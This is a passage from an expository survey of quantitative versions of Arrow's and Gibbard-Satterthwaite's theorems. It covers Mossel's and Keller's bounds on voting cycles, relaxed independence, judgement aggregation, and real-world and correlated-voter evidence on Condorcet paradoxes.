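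Whenever both voters are pivotal, at least one of the 36 combinations of their rankings produces a cycle, with everyone else's ranking unchanged. The probability of a paradox is therefore at least η³/36. For example, if each voter has 10% influence on the relevant pair, cycles occur in at least 1 in 36,000 profiles, whatever the size of the electorate.

Majority rule with many voters falls under a different case, in which no voter has influence above η on more than one pair. For this case, Mossel returns to Kalai's formula and compares the actual rule with one that decides each pair by checking whether a normally distributed variable exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is chosen to leave each alternative's chance of winning unchanged. A strong form of "Majority Is Stablest" shows that none of the formula's three averages can be much lower under the actual rule than under the cutoff rule.

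The problem is easier with normally distributed variables because they represent averages over many people, so no individual can be a dictator. Suppose none of the three collective answers is almost certain. Each answer has a value it takes at least half the time, and at least two of the answers share this value, say "yes". By inverse hypercontractivity, both are "yes" with probability at least 1/8. The third answer is also "yes" with reasonable probability, and applying the inequality again shows that all three are "yes" reasonably often. A similar argument covers rules with one nearly certain answer. The only exceptions are rules that almost always put the same alternative at the top or bottom. For all others, Mossel obtains a paradox probability of at least (ε/2)²⁰/8, after allowing for the error in replacing votes with normal variables.

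Dictatorships appear in the remaining case, where one voter has influence above η on at least two pairs. No other voter can then have influence above η on any pair, since that would return us to the case with two pivotal voters. Mossel fixes the influential voter's ranking in each of the six possible ways, which gives six rules for the other voters. If any of these rules often produces cycles, the original rule does so at least a sixth as often. If none does, each must almost always put some alternative at the top or bottom. Replacing the nearly constant decisions with constant ones then gives a rule that is close to the original and never produces a cycle, so by the characterisation it must be on the list.

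For more than three alternatives, Mossel applies the theorem to every set of three and adds up the errors over all pairs, which gives the factor k².

Most of these steps lose only a power of ε. The exponential loss comes from replacing votes with normal variables, which is accurate enough only if every relevant influence is extremely small. The cutoff η must therefore be roughly exp(−C/ε²¹). If two voters have influence just above the cutoff, the argument guarantees only η³/36, so the cutoff determines the final bound.

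Mossel avoids this replacement in another version of the theorem, which works well when the electorate isn't too large. It puts the cutoff at ε/n. If every voter's influence on a pair is below this cutoff, their influences add up to less than ε, and the rule's decision on that pair must be nearly constant. For three alternatives and ε below 1/324, any IIA rule with a paradox probability below ε³/(36n³) is within 10ε of the list. This bound shrinks as the electorate grows, but far more slowly than 6⁻ⁿ.

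### Keller's bound

Keller replaces Mossel's exponential bound with a cubic one. An IIA rule on three alternatives at distance ε from the list has a paradox probability of at least Cε³, where C is again a constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. For k alternatives, the bound is C(ε/k²)³.

Keller's proof uses another way of writing Kalai's formula. The paradox probability equals

P(a beats b and b beats c) + P(a beats c and c beats b) − P(a beats both b and c).

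Two rankings put a first: a, b, c and a, c, b. The first term covers a, b, c and one of the two cycles, and the second covers a, c, b and the other cycle. Subtracting the probability that a comes first therefore leaves only the probability of a cycle.

Each term is the probability that two events about different pairs happen together. Keller bounds the added terms from below with inverse hypercontractivity and the subtracted term from above with ordinary hypercontractivity. If the collective decision on at least one pair is almost constant, the lower bounds together exceed the upper bound by an amount of order ε³. For rules near a dictatorship, Keller fixes the near-dictator's ranking, as Mossel did, and applies the same estimates to the other voters. Rules farther from the list still require Mossel's theorem.

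The power of three is the best possible. In Keller's example, b always beats a, b beats c unless a large enough majority prefers c, and c beats a unless a large enough majority prefers a. The thresholds are set so that each of the last two results is reversed with probability ε. The usual outcome is b, c, a. The rule is at distance ε from the list, because making b always beat c would put b permanently at the top. A cycle requires both reversals at once, so that c beats b and a beats c while b still beats a. But a voter who ranks c above b tends to have c high up, and is less likely to rank a above c. The two reversals therefore rarely occur together, and the probability of a cycle is about ε³, up to a logarithmic factor.

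With very many voters, the standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives a paradox probability in the example of about 1 in 400 at a distance of 10%, 1 in 2,800 at 5%, and 1 in 290,000 at 1%. Cycles become about seven times rarer between 10% and 5%, and the ratio for each halving approaches eight at smaller distances. Keller's lower bound falls by a factor of exactly eight whenever the distance halves. For balanced rules, Kalai's bound only halves when the distance halves. In Mossel's bound, halving ε multiplies the exponent by 2²¹, or about two million.

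The constants are a problem at ordinary distances. Consider an IIA rule on three alternatives that is 10% away from the list, with 100 voters:

| Source of the bound | Paradox probability is at least |
|---|---|
| Mossel's main theorem, if C = 1 | 1 in a number with over 400 quintillion digits |
| The exact theorem | 1 in a 78-digit number |
| Mossel's version for limited electorates | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

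If C is 1, Mossel's main bound at this distance exceeds the exact theorem's 6⁻ⁿ only when there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ voters. The result matters because a single positive bound holds for electorates of every size, but its value is too small to be useful in practice.

At a distance of 10%, Keller's proven bound is even weaker than Mossel's. The proof contains the expression ε³/50,000, which would be 1 in 50 million at that distance, but Keller proves a bound with this constant only for distances below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³. At greater distances, the proof uses the value of Mossel's bound at that tiny distance. Keller acknowledges that the constant is extremely low and lists finding a better one as a main open problem. The theorem shows how quickly the minimum paradox probability falls as rules get closer to the list, but it doesn't give a usable minimum for a rule that is 10% away.

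The same difficulty affects testing. Mossel points out that the theorem justifies testing whether an IIA rule is nearly transitive by drawing random profiles and looking for cycles. If enough draws produce no cycles, the rule is probably close to one on the list. But the number of draws must be large compared with one divided by the bound, and with the proven constants that is too many to carry out for a large electorate.

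### What the theorems rule out

Some rules satisfy IIA, unanimity and non-dictatorship exactly and produce a cycle only very rarely. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, describes one for the related problem of sorting objects into categories when every category must contain at least one object. The rule gives a fixed output unless the voters are unanimous. Filmus notes that the same issue arises with Mossel's theorem.

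A voting rule could rank a, b, c by default and reverse a comparison only when every voter disagrees with it. With ten voters, it departs from the default on about 0.3% of profiles and produces a cycle on about 1 in 1,060. With 100 voters, it produces a cycle on about 1 in 10³⁰. The rule satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator, but it still ranks a above b when 99 of the 100 voters prefer b.

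The same construction can produce a near-dictatorship. Suppose voter 1's ranking replaces the default, and ten other voters can overrule voter 1 on a pair only if all ten disagree with voter 1. Cycles again occur on about 1 profile in 1,060. Voter 1 isn't a dictator, but gets exactly the ranking they want more than 99% of the time.

Both rules rely on the fact that a large random electorate rarely agrees unanimously. As *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) explains, quantitative versions of the theorem drop the unanimity assumption and list rules with a permanent winner or loser as exceptions. Assuming unanimity wouldn't remove these exceptions, because a rule can satisfy unanimity exactly and still be extremely close to one with a permanent winner.

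Mossel's theorem implies that as the paradox probability of an IIA rule approaches zero, the rule must get closer to a rule on the list. On nearly every profile, it either follows or reverses one voter's ranking of some of the alternatives, or applies comparisons that were settled in advance. It may satisfy the other axioms exactly, but it largely fails to do what people wanted from them, which was to make the collective ranking respond to the voters as a group.

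The theorem doesn't imply that a rule with a low but ordinary failure rate, such as 1 in 400, is nearly a dictatorship. Keller's example has that rate at a distance of 10%, and two of its three comparisons are fairly responsive to votes. With 10,001 random voters, c beats b if it gets more than about 50.6% of the votes, and a needs the same share to beat c. Random votes split almost evenly, so this small handicap makes the default result win 90% of the time in each of these comparisons. The third comparison is much harder to defend, because b beats a however people vote.

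Another of Keller's results suggests that the cubic rate requires this fixed comparison. Keller measures how far the decision on each pair is from being constant or depending on a single voter, and takes the smallest of these distances, ε. When ε is small, the paradox probability is at least about Cε^(9/8), where C is a constant, so halving ε reduces the bound by a factor of only about 2.2. A rule can therefore reach the cubic rate only if, for at least one pair, its decision is almost always the same or almost always determined by one voter.

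Keller finds a similar contrast in the smallest possible paradox probability for n voters. Some rules attain the exact theorem's minimum of 6⁻ⁿ. In one such rule, b always beats a, while c beats b, and a beats c, only by unanimous vote. A cycle then arises only when everyone ranks a first, c second and b third. This rule violates unanimity, since b beats a even when everyone prefers a. If no comparison has a fixed outcome or is decided by a single voter, the paradox probability is at least about C × 0.458ⁿ for some constant C, which is far larger than 6⁻ⁿ when n is large. Keller knows of a rule of this kind with a paradox probability of at most 0.471ⁿ.

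Part of the argument holds beyond elections. Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, consider any fixed set of yes/no questions and any condition for a combination of answers to be consistent. Each person gives a consistent combination, and a separate function of people's answers decides each question. If the collective answers are consistent with high enough probability, these functions must be close to ones that always give consistent answers. How restrictive this result is depends on which functions those are. For example, when a court must reach a guilty verdict exactly if it accepts both of two findings, the consistent rules that respect unanimity are oligarchies, in which the answer is "yes" only if every member of some fixed group says so. The general theorem also has far weaker bounds than Mossel's. The probability of inconsistency it allows involves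 a tower of repeated exponentials, which grows taller as the permitted distance shrinks.

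## Does it help to relax a different axiom?

Mossel's and Keller's theorems cover rules that satisfy IIA exactly and occasionally produce a cycle. By contrast, many familiar rules, including the Borda count, always produce a transitive ranking but violate IIA. One might therefore hope for a rule that is always transitive, almost always satisfies IIA, and isn't close to a dictatorship.

### Letting IIA fail

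To measure how often a rule violates IIA, draw a random profile. Then draw another at random from the profiles in which every voter ranks a and b the same way as before. A rule is η-IIA if, for every pair a and b, it ranks the two differently on these profiles with probability at most η. For the Borda count with three alternatives and very many voters, η is about 15%. (The Borda margins between a and b on the two profiles have a correlation of 8/9, and Sheppard's formula gives arccos(8/9)/π.)

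Noam Nisan sketched an argument that extends the theorems to η-IIA rules, and Mossel wrote it up with some corrections. The argument starts with a rule F that always outputs a ranking and is η-IIA, and uses it to define another rule, G. For each possible list of votes between a and b, G ranks a above b if F does so on most of the profiles with those votes. G satisfies IIA by construction.

Suppose that F ranks a above b on a fraction p of the profiles with a given list of votes. Two random profiles from this group give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). F and G disagree on a fraction of these profiles equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most 2p(1 − p). F and G therefore rank a and b differently on at most a fraction η of all profiles. With k alternatives there are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so the two rules give different outputs on at most a fraction k²η/2 of profiles.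 F never produces a cycle, so G can produce one only where they differ. If k²η/2 is below the bound in Mossel's theorem, G must be close to a rule on Mossel's list, and so must F.

The theorem for η-IIA rules therefore applies when η is below 2/k² times the old bound, whatever the number of voters. Keller's bound makes this threshold proportional to ε³ for three alternatives, but with the same tiny constant as before. Both thresholds are far below 15%, so the theorem applies only to rules under which irrelevant alternatives hardly ever matter, and not to the Borda count.

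In *Information and Preference Aggregation*, Campbell and Kelly (2000) kept transitivity and unanimity and found that even a small relaxation of IIA "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for rules without a dictator. This is compatible with the previous result, because a rule can lack a dictator and still be very close to a dictatorship. Suppose 11 voters adopt voter 1's ranking unless the other ten all submit the same ranking, which is then adopted instead. This rule satisfies transitivity and unanimity, has no dictator, and has an η below 1 in 5 million, yet voter 1's ranking prevails on all but about 1 profile in 10 million. A relaxation can also let a comparison use only a little extra information and still have a large η. With three alternatives, only one other alternative can affect each Borda comparison, and it changes the result 15% of the time.

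Another option is to require IIA for only some pairs of alternatives. Campbell and Kelly (1995), in *Nondictatorially Independent Pairs*, assumed transitivity, unanimity, and voters who might rank any four alternatives in any order. With m alternatives, at most 2/m of the pairs can then satisfy IIA without one voter dictating the result. That is 9 of the 45 pairs for ten alternatives, and 99 of the 4,950 for a hundred.

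### Letting voters gain from lying

Many elections need only a winner. An *election rule* picks one winner for every profile, and it is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while the other votes stay the same. Mossel gives an example showing that the Borda count is not strategy-proof. Voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d and voter 2 ranks c, a, d, b, so a wins. If voter 2 submits c, d, b, a instead, the winner is c, which voter 2 prefers.

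Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every non-dictatorial election rule with at least three possible winners, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The strategy-proof rules, under which misreporting never helps, either let one voter choose from a fixed set of alternatives, or have only two possible winners and never make an alternative lose because it gained support.

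*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives lower bounds on how often a random lie succeeds. The profile, the voter who lies and the false ranking are all chosen at random. If an election rule for n voters and three alternatives is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the lie gets the voter a better winner with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is an extremely small constant. If the rule is also *neutral*, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike, the bound is C′ε²/n, where C′ is a constant of reasonable size.

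Their proof turns the problem into one about IIA. Suppose one voter moves c to a different place in their ranking but leaves a and b in the same order, and this changes the winner from a to b. Since both rankings order a and b the same way, a voter whose true ranking is one of them would gain by reporting the other. So if lies rarely succeed, one voter's placement of c rarely decides between a and b. The argument is harder when many voters move c, because c may win after only some of them have moved it, but Friedgut and colleagues prove an inequality that covers this case. They then construct a pairwise voting rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle, and apply the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem to it.

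Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to neutral rules with four or more alternatives. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the neutrality requirement, which rules that treat voters alike often can't meet. If two voters disagree about two alternatives, for example, such a rule must pick the same winner whichever voter supports it, so it can't treat the alternatives alike.

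| Result | Election rules covered | Manipulable share of profiles is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 alternatives | Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n if neutral |
| Isaksson and colleagues | neutral, k ≥ 4 alternatives | ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | any, k ≥ 3 alternatives | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) |

With four alternatives, 100 voters and a distance of 10%, the bound for neutral rules is about 1 in 10³⁰. The general bound is about 1 in 10²⁸⁸, which is weaker than the exact theorem's guarantee of one profile in 24¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁸. The general bound is stronger than the exact theorem's only above 225 voters. Mossel and Rácz wanted a bound that shrinks only polynomially and did not try to optimise the numbers. They wanted this because some computer scientists had hoped to protect elections with rules under which a profitable lie exists but is too hard to compute. A polynomial bound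 implies that random attempts will find such a lie in a polynomial number of tries, at least when votes are random. Friedgut and colleagues add that random attempts might work for only a few of the voters.

All three bounds shrink as the electorate grows, whereas Mossel's bound on cycles is the same for an electorate of any size. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, because under plurality one voter can change the winner only if the top two alternatives are tied or one vote apart. With three alternatives, n voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, about 1.5/√n of profiles are manipulable, which is 1.5% with 10,000 voters and 0.15% with a million. Yet plurality differs from every strategy-proof rule on at least about a third of profiles. An election rule can therefore come as close as we like to strategy-proofness, measured by the share of manipulable profiles, without getting any closer to a dictatorship.

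Groups of voters can still manipulate plurality. Mossel notes that a group needs to be only somewhat larger than the square root of the number of voters to succeed nearly always. In a group of 20,000 voters from an electorate of a million, about one in six rank the third-placed alternative first and prefer the runner-up to the winner. If these roughly 3,300 people vote for the runner-up instead, they will almost always change the result, because the winner's lead is usually smaller than that.

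### Accepting some dictatorial power

A rule could also satisfy transitivity and IIA exactly while giving different voters control over different alternatives. Campbell and Kelly (1993) showed in *t or 1 − t*, without assuming unanimity, that for any fraction t, either some voter dictates over a set containing at least a fraction t of the alternatives, or at least a fraction 1 − t of the ordered pairs have a ranking that doesn't depend on the votes.

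The trade-off comes from the blocks on Mossel's list. Suppose no block contains more than a fraction t of the m alternatives. Each alternative then shares its block with at most tm − 1 of the other m − 1, and the rule fixes its comparisons with the rest in advance. The voters can therefore affect at most a fraction (tm − 1)/(m − 1) of the comparisons, which is never more than t. With 100 alternatives, the rule fixes about 51% of comparisons if two voters each dictate over a block of 50, and about 91% if ten voters each dictate over a block of ten.

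Cato and Sekiguchi (2010), in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, showed that dividing power more equally always fixes more comparisons. With six alternatives, blocks of three, two and one alternatives fix 22 of the 30 ordered pairs, while three blocks of two fix 24. They also considered a requirement, similar to Amartya Sen's liberalism, that each person be decisive over at least one pair. With three people and ten alternatives, this requirement fixes at least 56 of the 90 ordered pairs. The minimum is reached only when two people control a pair each and the third controls the other six alternatives.

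Campbell and Kelly found similar trade-offs in other settings. *Lebesgue Measure and Social Choice Trade-offs* (1995) proves the same result for a continuous space of outcomes, with volume in place of the number of alternatives. *Trade-offs in the spatial model of resource allocation* (1996) restricts the domain to Euclidean preferences over public goods, which means that each person has an ideal allocation and prefers allocations closer to it. Even then, if the rule satisfies transitivity and IIA, any significant departure from dictatorship requires a substantial sacrifice of efficiency. *Social choice trade-off results for conditions on triples of alternatives* (2015) relates the extent of dictatorial power to how far the collective preferences are transitive and how freely voters can rank sets of three alternatives.

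### Judgements instead of rankings

Groups also have to combine opinions on questions that depend on each other. Nehama's *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* gives the example of three referees who accept a paper only if it is both original and of good quality. Referees 1 and 2 find it original, and referees 2 and 3 find it good. A majority therefore says yes to each question, but only referee 2 would accept the paper. This is the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986 for judges deciding a case.

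If referees answer the questions about originality and quality independently and at random, majority voting is inconsistent on 9.4% of profiles with three referees, and the rate approaches 25% as the number of referees grows. As with the court's two findings, the only rules that are always consistent and respect unanimity are oligarchies. Nehama proved that a rule that is almost always consistent must be close to an exactly consistent one, but the bound weakens as referees are added. For 100 referees, the theorem guarantees that a rule is within 10% of an exactly consistent one only if its inconsistency rate is below about 3 in 10 trillion.

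Nehama also allowed independence to fail, using a measure much like η-IIA. If a procedure answers m questions, and each answer depends on the votes on other questions with probability at most δ, then the procedure is within 2mδ of a fully independent one. Any theorem for independent procedures therefore extends to nearly independent ones, as in Nisan's argument.

*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on the number of referees. If a group uses one rule for all three questions and its answers are inconsistent rarely enough, the rule must be close to an oligarchy or to a constant answer. An oligarchy of s members says yes to a random question with probability 2⁻ˢ, so a nearly consistent rule that gives the answer yes to between 10% and 90% of random questions must be close to an oligarchy of at most three referees.

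*Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) shows that a rule must be inconsistent on at least about 18.5% of profiles if it returns yes and no equally often and its answers don't noticeably correlate with the votes of any small group. Some rules of this kind come as close to that figure as we like. Fair rules can therefore improve on majority rule's 25% in a large group, but not by much.

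### A general theorem

These problems have a common form. A *predicate* is a set of permitted combinations of answers, such as those in which the group accepts a paper exactly if it is original and good. Suppose a separate function decides each question. The functions form a *polymorphism* of the predicate if the collective answers are permitted whenever every individual's answers are. They form an *approximate polymorphism* if this holds with probability close to 1 on a random profile. An IIA voting rule that never produces a cycle is a polymorphism of the predicate whose permitted combinations are the rankings.

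Chase and colleagues studied predicates in which one answer is a function of the others. They show that a rule with few enough inconsistencies must be close to one that depends on only a small number of people, L. Parity functions are an exception and need a separate proof. With m premises, the L people can give only 2ᵐᴸ combinations of answers, all equally likely. If the rule that depends on them is inconsistent less than 1 time in 2ᵐᴸ, it is never inconsistent, so the list of exactly consistent rules applies to it.

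In these terms, Alekseev and Filmus prove that, for every predicate on yes/no questions, an approximate polymorphism is close to an exact one. Their bound improves from a tower of exponentials to a single exponential for predicates that still hold whenever a yes changes to a no. Nehama had left open whether relaxing consistency and independence ever allows substantially new procedures. The theorem shows that it doesn't for yes/no questions, provided that each question may have its own function.

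For questions with more than two answers, Alekseev and Filmus proved this only for some predicates. Filmus used their theorem in 2026 to study groups that sort objects into categories, none of which should be empty. The group decides on each object separately. Suppose it rarely leaves a category empty, and no object nearly always goes to the same category. Then the group copies the same person's sorting on nearly every profile, except that the rule may swap the names of the categories. How often the group may leave a category empty depends on the numbers of objects and categories and on how people's opinions are distributed, but not on the number of people.

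Sorting three objects into two categories, with neither category left empty, is the same problem as Condorcet's, because the permitted answers are the six triples that represented rankings in Kalai's formula. So if a large group votes by majority on each object, it leaves a category empty 8.8% of the time. With two objects and two categories the difficulty disappears, because everybody puts the objects in different categories and the group only has to decide which object goes in which.

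Filmus also considers groups that divide objects into clusters by voting on whether each pair belongs together. Here, nearly consistent rules are close to oligarchies, which put two objects together only if every member does. The exceptions are rules that almost always keep some pair apart.

### Where relaxation admits new rules

Plurality shows that strategy-proofness behaves differently from these consistency conditions. A manipulation requires a single voter to change the winner, which becomes less likely under many rules as the electorate grows. Cycles and inconsistent verdicts arise because the collective answers to different questions vary partly independently of each other, however many people vote, so they can occur even when no single voter is pivotal.

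Relaxing consistency can also admit new rules if the group must use the same function for every question. Suppose a committee votes on whether a design passes each of two tests and whether it needs more work. The design needs more work unless it passes both tests. The only functions that always give consistent answers are dictatorships. But Chase and colleagues found that some other functions are almost always consistent, and Alekseev and Filmus give an example. If at most 60% of the committee says yes to a question, the answer is yes only if members 1 and 2 both say yes. If more than 60% says yes, a yes from either of those two members is enough.

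When members of a large committee judge each test at random, about half say yes to each test and about three-quarters say that the design needs more work. Members 1 and 2 must therefore both pass the design on a test for it to count as passing, but either can send it back for more work. These answers are consistent, since the design avoids further work exactly when both members pass it on both tests. The function differs from a dictatorship on at least about 25% of random vote patterns, so it is new. Chase and colleagues show that among predicates in which one answer is a function of the others, such exceptions occur only when that function is "not both" or "neither". The committee gains little from this exception, because members 1 and 2 still decide everything and the other votes only show which kind of question is being asked.

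## Do the failures persist when voters are not random?

The lower bounds on cycles assume that voters choose their rankings independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Real voters belong to parties, follow the same news and talk to each other, so they agree more often than these assumptions imply. If the bounds depend on the assumptions, majority rule might hardly ever produce a cycle in practice. It would then come very close to meeting all of Arrow's conditions, since it satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator.

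Mossel relaxed the second assumption. The theorem still holds when some rankings are more common than others, provided voters stay independent, every ranking has at least some fixed minimum probability, and each ranking is as likely as its reverse. Suppose each voter has a 48% chance of ranking a, b, c, a 48% chance of ranking c, b, a, and a 1% chance of each of the other four rankings. With very many voters, majority rule still produces a cycle 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% when all rankings are equally likely. But the condition about reverses is strong, because it means voters split evenly on every pair of alternatives, apart from chance.

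### Cycles in real elections

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one by majority. With three alternatives and no ties, an election has a Condorcet winner exactly when it has no cycle. With more alternatives, there can still be a cycle among the losers. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Number of elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
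|---|---|---|
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1.3% |
| United States | 538 | 0.4% |
| Australia | 328 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 26.4% |

The Scottish elections averaged seven candidates. With seven candidates and a large electorate of independent, uniformly random voters, there would be no Condorcet winner about 37% of the time. The online polls come closer to the random model, but most were tiny, and some probably lacked a Condorcet winner because of ties.

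One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings and found a Condorcet winner in every case except the 2011 presidential election in Peru. That exception disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Four elections had a cycle among the alternatives ranked below the Condorcet winner. Earlier studies had found probable cycles in the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American election, so cycles seem to happen in national politics, but rarely.

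### Voters who influence each other

In *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, Koehler and Mossel drop the assumption of independence. They use a model from statistical physics in which voters tend to agree. For any profile, let D be the number of pairs of alternatives on which two voters disagree, added up over all ordered pairs of voters. The probability of the profile is proportional to

exp(−βD/n),

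where n is the number of voters. The parameter β is the inverse of temperature. At β = 0, voters are independent and uniformly random. As β rises and the temperature falls, profiles with less disagreement become more likely. Each voter considered alone is still equally likely to have any ranking, so the model doesn't favour any alternative in advance.

We can also think of the model as a process over time. At each step, a random voter picks a new ranking, with a slight bias towards the average opinion of the other voters. After many steps, the profile follows the distribution above.

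For three alternatives, the model changes abruptly at β = 3/4. When β is below 3/4 (above the critical temperature), a quantitative Arrow theorem holds. Any IIA rule at least ε away from every dictatorship, and from every rule with a fixed top or bottom alternative, has a paradox probability of at least δ, where δ depends on ε and β but not on the number of voters. When β is above 3/4, majority rule's paradox probability is exponentially small in the number of voters.

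Koehler and Mossel also found an exact formula for majority rule with very many voters. When β is below 3/4, the paradox probability is

1 − (3/2π) arccos(3/(4β − 9)).

| β | Majority rule's paradox probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| above 0.75 | tends to 0 |

Cycles disappear because mutual influence amplifies swings towards a consistent ranking much more than swings towards a cycle. Three matching answers to the three questions in Kalai's formula form a cycle, so the sum of the three margins, each the yeses minus the noes, measures how far the electorate leans towards one. No individual has cyclic preferences, so this sum varies little even when voters are independent, and influence has little to amplify. At β = 0.7, the variance of the sum is only 1.3 times as large as with independent voters, while the variance of swings towards a consistent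 ranking is 15 times as large. As β approaches 3/4, the consistent swings grow without limit and outweigh any lean towards a cycle.

Very little influence is enough to reach this point. With 10,000 voters and β = 0.7, two randomly chosen voters agree on a pair of alternatives only about 50.06% of the time. With a million voters, the vote on a pair would usually be within 0.4 percentage points of an even split. Large elections are seldom that close on every pair, so real electorates with shared opinions look more like the model below its critical temperature, where majority rule works well. The comparison is rough because all agreement in the model comes from voters influencing each other, whereas in real elections some candidates are simply more popular.

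The proof for β below 3/4 shows that an event's probability tends to zero in the model with correlated voters if and only if it tends to zero under independent voters. Mossel's theorem can therefore be extended to the correlated voters. For k alternatives, Koehler and Mossel prove their theorem when β is below 1/(k − 1). They conjecture that the critical value is 3/(k + 1), which is 3/4 for three alternatives.

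Stronger correlation between voters doesn't always make paradoxes rarer. In a second model, voters come in pairs and influence only their partners. As β increases from zero, majority rule's paradox probability first falls from 8.8% to about 7.1%, at β ≈ 0.5, and then rises back towards 8.8%. When partners always agree, each pair acts as a single voter, so the electorate is half as large but equally random. The quantitative theorem holds in this model at every fixed β. Koehler and Mossel expect something similar in a society with a few close-knit communities and little contact between them. They conjecture that the theorem holds for any network of voters when influence is weak enough, but have proved it only for these two models.

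### Opinions along a line

The nature of the options can also make cycles impossible. Suppose a council is setting a tax rate. Each member has a favourite rate and, among rates on the same side of that favourite, prefers the closer ones. Such preferences are called *single-peaked* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*). Duncan Black identified them in 1948 as a way to avoid Condorcet's paradox.

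Take any three rates, low, middle and high. Nobody ranks the middle rate last, which leaves four possible rankings:

- low, middle, high
- middle, low, high
- middle, high, low
- high, middle, low

Only people with the first ranking prefer low to middle. If they are a majority, their ranking is the collective one and there is no cycle. The same is true of people with the last ranking, the only ones who prefer high to middle. If neither group is a majority and the number of voters is odd, the middle rate beats both of the others, so again there is no cycle. Majority rule therefore satisfies transitivity, IIA and unanimity here without a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the voters can't have every possible ranking.

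The argument involves only three alternatives at a time, so the alternatives don't all have to share a single line. As *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) explains, Arrow showed that majority rule is still transitive if each set of three has its own line.

A large electorate is unlikely to be exactly single-peaked, because one voter with an unusual ranking can break the pattern. If ten voters rank three alternatives uniformly at random, the chance that their preferences are single-peaked on some line is about 5%. With 100 voters, it is about 1 in 10¹⁷. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) also considers electorates whose members tend to agree, but even for strong agreement it proves only that the probability is above 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

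But majority rule can produce a clear winner even when preferences fit this pattern much less exactly. Suppose 10% of voters choose at random among the four rankings above, and the other 90% choose at random among all six. The middle rate gets an expected 52.5% of the vote against each of the others. With 100,000 voters, it will almost certainly beat both, even though many thousands of people rank it last. Barbaro and Kurella similarly say of their surveys that a few ideological divisions may make preferences orderly enough to prevent cycles most of the time.

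But the guarantee can fail when there is a second dimension, for example when voters judge parties on both taxes and immigration. Elkind and colleagues prove that, under one natural definition, every profile with up to four alternatives, including Condorcet's original cycle, is single-peaked in two dimensions.

### A worst-case profile with some noise

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia 2020) argues that domain restrictions and uniformly random voters are both unrealistic. Xia adapts smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why some algorithms that are very slow in the worst case are fast in practice. An adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a permitted set. For example, a voter might usually rank a, b, c but occasionally submit a different ranking. Each voter then draws a ranking independently from their own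 distribution, so the adversary can coordinate voters' underlying opinions but not the noise.

Whether cycles become rare depends on the mixtures of the permitted distributions. A mixture produces a cycle if the pairwise majority winners would form one in an electorate that matched the mixture exactly, where a tie can count as a win for either alternative. Suppose every permitted distribution gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. If no mixture produces a cycle, the probability of a cycle is exponentially small in the number of voters, whatever the adversary does. If some mixture does, the adversary can keep that probability above a positive constant for arbitrarily large electorates.

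The tax example, with its 10% of single-peaked voters, falls in the first group. An example of the second has three equal blocs of voters, one for each of Condorcet's rankings. Each voter submits their bloc's ranking with probability 90% and a uniformly random one otherwise. In expectation, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with 65% of the vote. The noise does not break this cycle, which becomes more likely as the electorate grows.

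Any model that treats the alternatives alike also falls in the second group, because mixing its distributions can produce the uniform distribution, under which every pair ties. To rule out cycles in Xia's framework, we therefore have to assume something about which alternatives people tend to prefer. People don't normally arrange an electorate to produce a cycle, but an optimising system that selects a rule's inputs might.

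Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, study a similar model for rules that choose a winner. An adversary picks a complete profile, and a small amount of noise then changes each voter's ranking independently. They test a form of IIA under which, if a wins, changing the votes can't make b win instead unless somebody changes their order of a and b. Plurality, the Borda count and the other standard rules in their study all violate it. For each rule, the adversary can pick a profile where the violation almost certainly remains after small amounts of noise when there are many voters.

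The reason is geometric. A profile can be described as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Noise in a large electorate moves this point only slightly and predictably, so if every nearby profile also violates IIA, the violation survives. But a small group can change the winner by lying only when the election is nearly tied. Nearly tied profiles form a thin layer, and noise usually moves the profile out of it. Under all the rules in the study, successful lies by groups much smaller than √n therefore become rare as the electorate grows.

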